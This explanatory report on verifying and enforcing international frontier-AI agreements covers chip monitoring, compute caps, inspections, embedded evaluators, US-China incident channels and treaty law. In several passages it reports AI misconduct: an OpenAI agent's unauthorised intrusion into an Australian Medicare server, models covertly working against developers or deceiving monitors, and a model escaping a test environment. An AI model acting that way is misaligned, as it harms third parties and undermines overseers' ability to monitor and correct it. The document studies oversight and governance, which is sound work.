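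A chip could also report its own location. A server sends it a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 4 milliseconds puts the chip at most 600 kilometres away, so a chip that answers a server in Abu Dhabi that fast cannot be in Shanghai. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but someone who extracted the key could move the chip to Shanghai and have another device answer from Abu Dhabi. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that existing chips were probably not secure enough against a capable government, and that better ones were at least two years away. A tamper-proof device fitted beside existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

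Testimony needs no new technology, and an engineer who ran a secret training run knows more about it than a power meter can show. But people are less likely to testify in a country that punishes disclosure harshly, so two states with identical whistleblower clauses could produce very different amounts of evidence. Intelligence gathering favours states with more advanced surveillance. The United States can photograph a suspected data centre in China from space, while Ghana would have to trust the US account of what the picture showed.

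Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence: features built into chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews, and intelligence. They consider the layers largely independent, so a party would have to defeat all of them to cheat. The layers may be less independent in a state that controls its laboratories closely, because the same officials could falsify logs, coach staff and choose who gets an interview.

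### Chips that apply the rules themselves

Some of this hardware could prevent a breach as well as record one. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would need an operating licence from an international regulator. They also suggest putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still answer users' questions, because sending text takes little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently join a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data. This arrangement would require physical access and monitoring but only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see anyone's code.

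The parties must agree on who may withhold licences. If licences expired every 90 days and the United States, China and a treaty body all had to agree to renew them, either country could shut down the other's data centres by refusing. If licences instead continued until all three agreed to stop them, a cheating state could veto the withdrawal of its own. Requiring only two of the three to agree would avoid both problems, but each country would have to accept that the other could join the treaty body and outvote it. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through hardware. If the chips were American designs, China would also worry that the designer might have built in a backdoor.

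### Different duties need different proof

Suppose a treaty limits each training run to 10^25 FLOP. A data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, which gives it 900,000 chip-days of computing over 90 days. Its logs attribute 700,000 of these to customer services and small experiments. If the logs are true, the remaining 200,000 chip-days, at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, allow at most:

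200,000 × 86,400 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is below the limit. To exceed it at the same efficiency, the operator would need about 90,000 more chip-days, so roughly an eighth of the logged work would have to be fake. Verifiers could repeat 25 randomly chosen entries of equal size in a computing centre that both sides trust. If a repeat always exposes a fake, they would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

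Efficiency is a bigger problem, because at 60 per cent the 200,000 unexplained chip-days would be enough for 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP even if every entry were true. Baker and colleagues list two unsolved research problems here: estimating the best achievable efficiency, and detecting code and data designed to defeat a repeat of the computation. Checking each data centre separately is not enough, since a second centre with a similar number of unexplained chip-days could contribute to the same run.

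Even perfect chip records would not show that anyone had tested whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. To confirm that, verifiers need the test questions, the results and proof that the developer tested the same model it released. They could compare digital fingerprints of the tested and released weights, which would differ if the developer had changed a single number. They also have to judge whether the test was adequate, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluations is immature. A good test would still not show how much computing went into the model or whether the developer was hiding another one.

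Checking whether a company has met a duty to report incidents requires evidence of what happened and when the company learned about it. OpenAI says it discovered its agent's June intrusion into the Australian Medicare server only in August. A model that had passed its tests and stayed under the compute limit could still have carried out such an intrusion. Verifiers would need records of what the agent did, the victim's logs and perhaps interviews with the engineers. A laboratory that reports no incidents may simply not have been looking for them.

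Complying with a compute limit does not prove that a model is safe, because a model such as DeepSeek's V3 can be highly capable with much less computing. Baker and colleagues treat choosing a useful rule and checking whether a party obeys it as separate problems.

### Fifty data centres, two breaches

Suppose one party has 50 data centres and is breaking the agreement in 2 of them. Inspectors visit 10, chosen at random. The chance that they miss both is:

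(40 ÷ 50) × (39 ÷ 49) ≈ 0.64

They therefore have about a 36 per cent chance of finding at least one breach, assuming they recognise a breach when they visit it.

| Inspection plan | Chance of finding at least one breach |
|---|---|
| 10 random sites | 36% |
| 10 random sites, with each visit to a breach detecting it half the time | 19% |
| 10 random sites every quarter, drawn afresh from all 50, for a year | 84% |
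| 34 random sites | 90% |
| All 25 sites that the party opens, with both breaches in the other 25 | 0% |

The quarterly plan works only if the party does not move the evidence of its breaches between visits. If routine visits would be too infrequent to catch a party moving its chips, Scher and Thiergart suggest adding continuous monitoring, with cameras and perimeter controls to prevent smuggling.

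The party chooses which 25 sites to open and knows where the breaches are, so it can keep those sites closed. More visits to the open sites would not then find a breach. If the 25 sites had been chosen at random, inspecting all of them would find a breach about 76 per cent of the time. The inspectors could honestly report that the 25 open sites complied, as the IAEA does for the facilities it selects under a voluntary offer, but not that the party complied.

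If inspectors could demand entry to even 3 of the 25 closed sites, chosen at random, they would have a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one breach. A tip from a whistleblower could raise that chance a great deal. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives any member the right to request a challenge inspection at any location in another member's territory, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

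### Who can examine a model now

The European Commission can demand access to a model under the AI Act, but it is less clear how deep that access should go. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term. They say evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Evaluators who can only type questions into a model may miss an ability that its safeguards conceal. They could learn much more if they were also able to switch off the safeguards, inspect the weights and read the training records.

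National AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, mostly depend on agreements with developers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group on AI risk, OpenAI said that it had worked with both institutes and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for launch. Seeing several versions is useful because later training can change what a model does. But an institute that relies on agreement cannot normally insist on another test, and the developer can choose which versions to share.

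On 12 September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators with access similar to its employees', and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

### What the embedded evaluators have received

At Anthropic, METR has come closest to employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted text.

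Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom so far. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. It pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar standard in principle by ruling out equity and financial dependence. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic's fees, but it could still lose Anthropic as a client.

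OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, each with a narrower task:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It will also test the company's monitoring.
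- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "deep access" to internal models and systems, including source code and training data where an evaluation needs them. Its critics focus on who controls that access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Transluce can access only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, and that METR's task is narrower than the one it proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the companies disclosed these limits in their own announcements.

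Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo, one of the assessors, may talk freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which could discourage employees from sharing awkward information. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

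Apollo is also restricted in what it can publish from these conversations. If an engineer told its team that a safety monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could report this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo proved it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Judging by the published terms, he is right, because an employee who could speak only to listed colleagues and could not use Slack would not have ordinary employee access.

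Access is also of limited use without enough people to review the material. When three outside researchers investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A treaty body with dozens of laboratories to check would have the same problem on a larger scale.

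### Passing the results to other states

Japan could read METR's published conclusion about how fast Anthropic's models were improving, but not most of the evidence behind it. In a separate study that began before the September promise, METR examined data on training, computing and unreleased models at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

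METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He said that publishing what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The safety reason for not helping others go faster is genuine, but it coincides with the company's commercial interest, and an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed to a particular redaction.

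METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Japan could reasonably give some weight to an evaluator that publishes such a conclusion. China would have less reason to trust an American non-profit that was given access by an American company.

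METR could not simply send Japan the missing evidence either. It holds confidential material from governments as well as developers, and METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels, from public to restricted even within the organisation. The European Commission must also protect the trade secrets it obtains under the AI Act. Some results would be dangerous to share with anyone. A full record of a test in which a model helped to design a pathogen could serve as instructions for repeating the work, and details of a model's successful escape from a test environment could help someone bring about another.

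Timing is a smaller difficulty. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use. But if the model is already running in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati government may need a warning before the problem is fixed.

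Nuclear inspectors have dealt with comparable secrets. The IAEA generally gives states its conclusions about another state but not the detailed data behind them. States accept these conclusions partly because they agreed on the agency's methods and help to govern it. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that could measure plutonium from weapons without revealing a weapon's design. Inspectors would see only a green or red light, showing whether the plutonium met agreed criteria. The three never put the system into regular use.

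An AI evaluation could work in a similar way. Japan and OpenAI would approve the same test program and run it in a sealed part of a processor, called a trusted execution environment. This would hide the weights from Japan and release only the score. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a major government. Even the score might be too sensitive to share. If it showed that an unreleased model was exceptionally good at breaking into computers, every intelligence service that learned the result would have a reason to steal the model.

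## Warnings, breaches and penalties

If an AI agent breaks into another country's computers, that country's government needs a quick warning and needs to know whether the break-in was an accident or an attack. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for such warnings.

### One channel, two descriptions

Each government published its own summary. The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026". The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has almost the same sentences, but with "SI" instead of "AI" and "by November"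 instead of "in November".

SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* The White House treats "SI" and "AI" as synonyms, so the difference has no practical effect yet. That could change if American officials began to use "super intelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, because an intrusion by an ordinary agent might then fall outside the channel.

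Still, the two summaries agree more closely than the governments' statements did after the leaders' summit in Beijing in May. China announced an intergovernmental AI dialogue, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also mentioned (the Chinese statement is in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*). But Washington at first issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

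Neither September summary defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger for an alert was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian Medicare server would probably have fit Triolo's description but not Chan's.

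A warning also has to be believable. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, doubts that Beijing or Washington could currently assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A government that had attacked could use the channel to call the attack an accident. The sender could support its account with the agent's logs, but these might reveal how the laboratory works. A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina also worries that malfunctions could be misread, and suggests rehearsing scenarios together or in parallel.

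The choice of officials matters too. The United States and China sent different kinds of officials to their AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. The American delegation was made up of technical experts and the Chinese one of political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. With similar staffing during a crisis, an American engineer might have to explain an AI agent's behaviour to a Chinese diplomat.

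### Why companies have to report first

Triolo said that each government would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, explains why company reporting is needed by comparing the channel with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. Governments use those centres to send notifications about their own weapons, so they already have the information, but private companies hold most of the information about frontier AI. If an OpenAI agent entered a hospital's computers in Shanghai, the US government might first hear of it from the Chinese government.

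The US government mostly encourages developers to cooperate voluntarily, and Al-Sayed notes that some of the summer's intrusions became known only because the companies reported them. California does require reports, but they go to a state emergency office. China's deadlines are shorter. Since November 2025, most network operators there have had to report a serious cyber incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one. The rules mainly cover damage to networks in China, so they might not apply if an Alibaba agent broke into a hospital's network in Ohio.

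The thresholds for company reports and for warnings between governments also have to match. If American law required companies to report only deaths and injuries, but the two governments agreed to warn each other of any unauthorised access, the United States would have promised to share information that it had no legal power to collect.

Even a well-staffed channel would remain voluntary. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes it as a confidence-building measure, with no verification or enforcement. Such measures can be useful, as when President Obama used a hotline with Cold War origins in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. But they are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement called the Vienna Document. China suspended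 maritime safety meetings with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. An AI channel suspended after a similar quarrel would be unavailable when a misunderstanding was most dangerous.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks to keep AI always under human control (The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026)). They also agreed to draw up an action plan for their countries' overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). They announced no major breakthrough, and by early December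 neither government appeared to have published a threshold or procedure for the incident channel.

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA reported that the understanding appeared in no written statement. In a written joint declaration with Putin that day, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

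An oral agreement can bind states. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers only written agreements, but it does not affect any legal force that oral ones have. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in conversation. The minister had written down what he said, so the court knew the words. The public record of the Shenzhen understanding consists mainly of Bessent's descriptions, which vary between "any military decisions" and "major military actions". A ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile would break a rule about any military decision, but probably not one about major actions. Without agreed wording, China and the United States would each struggle to prove that the other had broken the understanding.

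The planned memorandum on crisis communication between the Chinese and US armed forces is a more suitable place for those words. The two sides agreed in September to conclude it as soon as possible, and their working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

### How soon a developer must report

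The EU, California and New York have already decided what developers must report and how fast.

| Rule | When time starts to run | First report due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Act sets no exact moment | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | When a signatory learns that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same |
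| California | When the developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, from January 2027 | When the developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours | The state's new AI office |

California and New York both require reports only for a short list of grave events, though New York's limit looks much stricter than California's. California's list covers a loss of control or a theft of model weights that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York adopted a similar list when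 it amended its law.

The EU code covers more kinds of harm and allows the first report to be incomplete. The developer must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report within 60 days. This suits incidents involving a runaway agent, because the developer may detect the problem long before finding its cause.

### The 84 days before Australia heard

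The OpenAI agent opened non-public files on the Australian Medicare server on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 30 days after that.

| Rule | In force in August 2026? | Did it cover the intrusion? | Latest date for a first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, under the AI Act | Yes, and OpenAI had signed it | Doubtful: the agent was in an internal exercise and the victim was outside the EU | 16 August, if this was a serious cybersecurity breach |
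| California | Yes | Probably not: nobody is known to have died or been injured | 26 August |
| New York, as amended | No | Probably not, for the same reason | 14 August |

California could have required a report if the agent had deceived OpenAI's monitors in a way that revealed a greater risk of catastrophe, but nothing published shows that the agent did so. OpenAI has filed incident reports with the European Commission, but it is not publicly known whether they covered the Medicare intrusion or when OpenAI sent them.

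New York's law would probably have made no difference even if it had been in force. The version that legislators passed in 2025, before they amended it, would have been more likely to cover the case because it included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, provided the behaviour showed an increased risk of critical harm.

None of these laws would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Its report would have gone to officials in Brussels, Sacramento or Albany, who would have had no clear duty to pass it on. Australia's privacy law puts the duty to report a data breach mostly on the organisation that holds the data, which cannot report a break-in it has not noticed. The Paris Call's promise to share information on serious incidents was made too late to cover this one.

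If all three deadlines had applied, and OpenAI had informed Canberra at the same time as the regulators, the shortest would have brought the warning forward by 27 days, to 14 August, still 57 days after the intrusion. To shorten the first 54 days, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents and review the logs soon after each exercise.

### What a state may do about a breach

A government does not need to prove a breach before taking unfriendly but lawful steps, which lawyers call retorsion. It can protest, recall its ambassador, or stop help it had no duty to give. The United States could lawfully stop inviting Chinese officials to AI safety exercises without needing a reason. Refusing chip licences is less clearly lawful, because trade law restricts export bans.

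In international law, a countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take to make another state stop or repair a breach. If China banned exports of a metal to the United States in breach of trade rules, the ban could be a countermeasure only if the United States had first broken a duty it owed to China. News reports use the word more loosely, for almost any retaliation. China's Commerce Ministry threatened "countermeasures" in November against the new American chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

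The International Law Commission's 2001 articles set limits on countermeasures. The injured state must first call on the other to comply and offer to negotiate, though it can act at once if its rights would otherwise be lost. It may not use force or violate fundamental human rights, and it must choose a reversible measure where possible. It must also stop when the other state complies. The measure must be proportionate, which is often the hardest test to meet. After Hungary abandoned a joint dam project, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the Danube's water at their border for its own power station. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that Hungary had broken their treaty, but held that the diversion was disproportionate.

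A party can also suspend the treaty itself if another party commits a material breach, meaning that it wrongly repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured party can suspend or end it. In a larger treaty, a party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any other party can suspend its own performance only if the breach radically changes everyone's position, as secret weapons production might under a disarmament treaty. The Vienna Convention requires three months' notice except in cases of special urgency.

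Many treaties send problems to a compliance committee before anyone retaliates. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country can report itself, as Russia did in 1995 when it could not stop producing the banned chemicals on time. The parties restricted its exports and linked foreign aid to progress, and the factories closed by the end of 2000. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change gave its committee harsher powers. It could deduct 1.3 tonnes from a country's next emissions allowance for every tonne over its limit. Canada, which was heading far over its limit, announced in 2011 that it was withdrawing. Countries might also withdraw from an AI agreement if its committee could only punish, especially the countries with the largest laboratories.

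The UN Security Council can also impose sanctions, even if nobody has broken a treaty, but its permanent members can veto any that target them. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution that called on it to comply with the International Court of Justice's judgment in Nicaragua's favour. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided this problem. If one of the states in the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could restore the sanctions but could not block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, although Russia and China disputed its validity. An AI treaty could copy it, but the United States and China would have to give up in advance their power to veto sanctions against themselves.

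### Three members, three breaches

Under the nuclear arms treaty New START, the United States and Russia had matching duties, so each could retaliate in kind. Both had to limit their long-range nuclear weapons and send each other data about them. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation, and the United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications. The United States called this a lawful countermeasure, offered to reverse it, and stayed within the treaty's limits on weapons. Russia did not return to compliance, so retaliation in kind may fail even when, as here, the retaliating party has an equivalent duty to suspend.

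Suppose an AI agreement has three members. A treaty requires the first, the capped state, to prevent any training run above 10^26 FLOP in its territory. The same treaty requires the second, the reporting state, only to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The third, the pledging state, has made a non-binding promise to do both.

The capped state now lets a laboratory train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The reporting state has no cap to drop in response, but it could stop sending incident reports. If the capped state gains 10 from the larger model and loses 2 from the missing reports, breaking the treaty leaves it 8 better off. Withholding a report could also leave a hospital unprepared for a runaway agent, and the resulting harm would be hard to reverse and might violate the patients' rights.

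The reporting state could instead hide an intrusion for 84 days. The capped state has no reporting duty to suspend, so it might claim the right to exceed its cap. Exceeding the cap would very probably be disproportionate, because training a dangerous model can't be undone the way a late report can be corrected, especially if someone has copied the model. It would also put the pledging state at risk, though that state had nothing to do with the intrusion.

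| Breach | Response in kind | Lawful responses |
|---|---|---|
| The capped state allows an oversized training run | The reporting state has no cap to drop | Protest, retorsion and referral to a compliance committee if there is one. The reporting state could also suspend the treaty with notice, if the cap is essential, or take a proportionate countermeasure, such as withholding payments due under another agreement |
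| The reporting state hides an intrusion | The capped state has no reports to withhold | The same options, but suspension only if hiding it defeats the treaty's purpose. A countermeasure could delay technical data owed under another agreement |
| The pledging state does either | Other members can stop sharing what they share voluntarily | Public criticism, exclusion from meetings and other retorsion. No treaty suspension or countermeasure, unless it also broke a binding duty such as due diligence |

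The pledging state has fewer rights as well as fewer duties. If the capped state exceeds its limit, the pledging state cannot take countermeasures under a treaty it never joined, but it can protest and withdraw voluntary help.

Whether an oversized run breaches the agreement also depends on exactly what the capped state promised. It must "prevent" oversized runs, so one run may be enough for a breach. If it had promised only to take reasonable steps, and a laboratory had evaded careful inspectors, the capped state might not be in breach, in which case the other two could not lawfully take countermeasures against it.

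The WTO has dealt with a similar mismatch. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling. It could have retaliated against American services, but that would mostly have hurt its own small economy. So in 2007 WTO arbitrators let it suspend protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property, up to $21 million a year. This gave Antigua something it could legally withhold, but it has apparently never used the right, perhaps because it is small and depends on American tourists. An AI treaty could list in advance penalties that fall in a different area from the breach, but a member would still need the power and the will to impose them.

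### Who pays

Regulators punish companies much more directly than states punish one another. The EU can fine a developer a percentage of its turnover and restrict or recall its model. A state that breaks international law normally owes reparation, which may mean undoing the damage, paying compensation or apologising. International courts do not usually fine states, although the EU's Court of Justice can fine member states.

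Collecting money from a state can take decades. After mines in the Corfu Channel hit two British warships in 1946, the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000. Albania refused, and the two countries settled only in 1992, when Albania agreed to pay $2 million. The Security Council can enforce the court's judgments unless a permanent member vetoes the action. Sanctions may put more pressure on a government, but they often raise prices and put ordinary people out of work.

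If OpenAI broke the EU's reporting rules, the United States would owe Europe nothing, because it never accepted the AI Act. OpenAI's shareholders would bear the fine, and its customers might bear some of it through higher prices. The money would go to the EU's budget, so a hospital in Munich that had paid to rebuild its computers would have to sue for its losses. If OpenAI left Europe to avoid the fine, European businesses that relied on its models would also lose money.

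The company's home state can shift the cost again by retaliating. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion under competition law, and Trump threatened a trade investigation that could have led to tariffs. If he imposed tariffs on European cars over an AI fine, European carmakers would pay for a dispute about an American AI company. The EU might therefore hesitate to fine companies even when it clearly has the power to do so.

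States can agree in advance that the home state will pay for damage. Under the 1972 convention on damage by space objects, the state that launches a satellite is liable for the damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. When a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and received C$3 million in 1981. The United States has not accepted such liability for AI agents. Unless OpenAI paid voluntarily or a court ordered it to, Australia would have to pay to investigate the Medicare intrusion and secure the server.

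## Proposed agreements with unequal duties

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons, while five others could keep theirs. Several proposals for frontier AI borrow from this arrangement, and their critics point to the treaty's failures.

### What nuclear and non-nuclear states promised

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. These five promised not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states get them. The rest promised not to make or acquire the weapons, and to let inspectors check their civilian nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to nuclear power, and countries with the technology promised to share it. Every party also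 promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, a duty that falls mainly on the five.

The non-nuclear states have no easy way to enforce that last promise. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, tried to sue nine nuclear-armed states over disarmament at the International Court of Justice. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had already accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the court dismissed the cases against them without deciding whether they had negotiated in good faith.

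Even so, most states had good reasons to join. A country that gave up nuclear weapons gained some assurance that its neighbours would too, and many American allies relied on the United States to defend them. The non-nuclear states also had some leverage, because the treaty's initial term was 25 years and the parties would then vote on how long to extend it. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely and made political commitments, including one to finish negotiating a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it is still not in force, and the non-nuclear states no longer have a renewal vote.

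*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys how treaties like the Non-Proliferation Treaty end, and notes that India, Pakistan and Israel never signed that treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended the withdrawal just before it took effect, and announced it again in 2003. Many parties still do not accept that North Korea validly left.

*The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Free Beacon opinion piece, argues from this record that a similar treaty would not restrain AI. It counts five nuclear-armed states when the treaty was ratified and four more since, and it credits American protection with stopping most of the others. The count is a little unfair, because three of the four never joined and one of those, Israel, probably had a weapon before the treaty opened for signature. The total of nine is also lower than the 15 to 25 states that President Kennedy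 feared in 1963 might have the bomb in the 1970s. The argument about American protection is harder to answer, because nobody can show how many allies the treaty alone would have stopped. A state asked to give up frontier AI might want something comparable to that protection in return.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adapts the nuclear non-proliferation model to advanced chips through a Secure Chips Agreement, which would build on existing export controls. An International AI Agency would monitor national regulation, and the United States and its allies would develop frontier AI in a partnership with companies. The resulting classes of states would be much like those in the nuclear regime, except that China would be outside the leading group.

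### MIRI's draft treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They think developers do not know how to control such a system and that it could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would hold development back, possibly for decades.

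The United States and China would join first and form an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The ban would rule out a new model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but people could keep using existing AI.

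Members would also have to keep any group of more than 16 advanced chips in a monitored building. The limit is measured in Nvidia H100s, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed and efficiency assumed in earlier examples, 16 chips would reach the monitoring threshold in about 18 days, but would need almost five years to reach the ban:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

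Even the largest group that can legally go unmonitored could therefore do little on its own. These figures are provisional. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version published to accompany the MIRI leaders' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes its own thresholds as guesses that need more study.

The draft restricts research as well as chips, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power. The restrictions cover research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. A researcher who published a much more efficient training method might break the law without training a large model.

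A technical body would coordinate the monitoring, and the United States and China could each check compliance independently, partly through their intelligence agencies. Members would offer outsiders security and access to AI infrastructure, and could use sanctions, visa bans and export controls against those that refused. As a last resort, members would "disrupt" the development of superintelligence, and this disruption could include sabotage.

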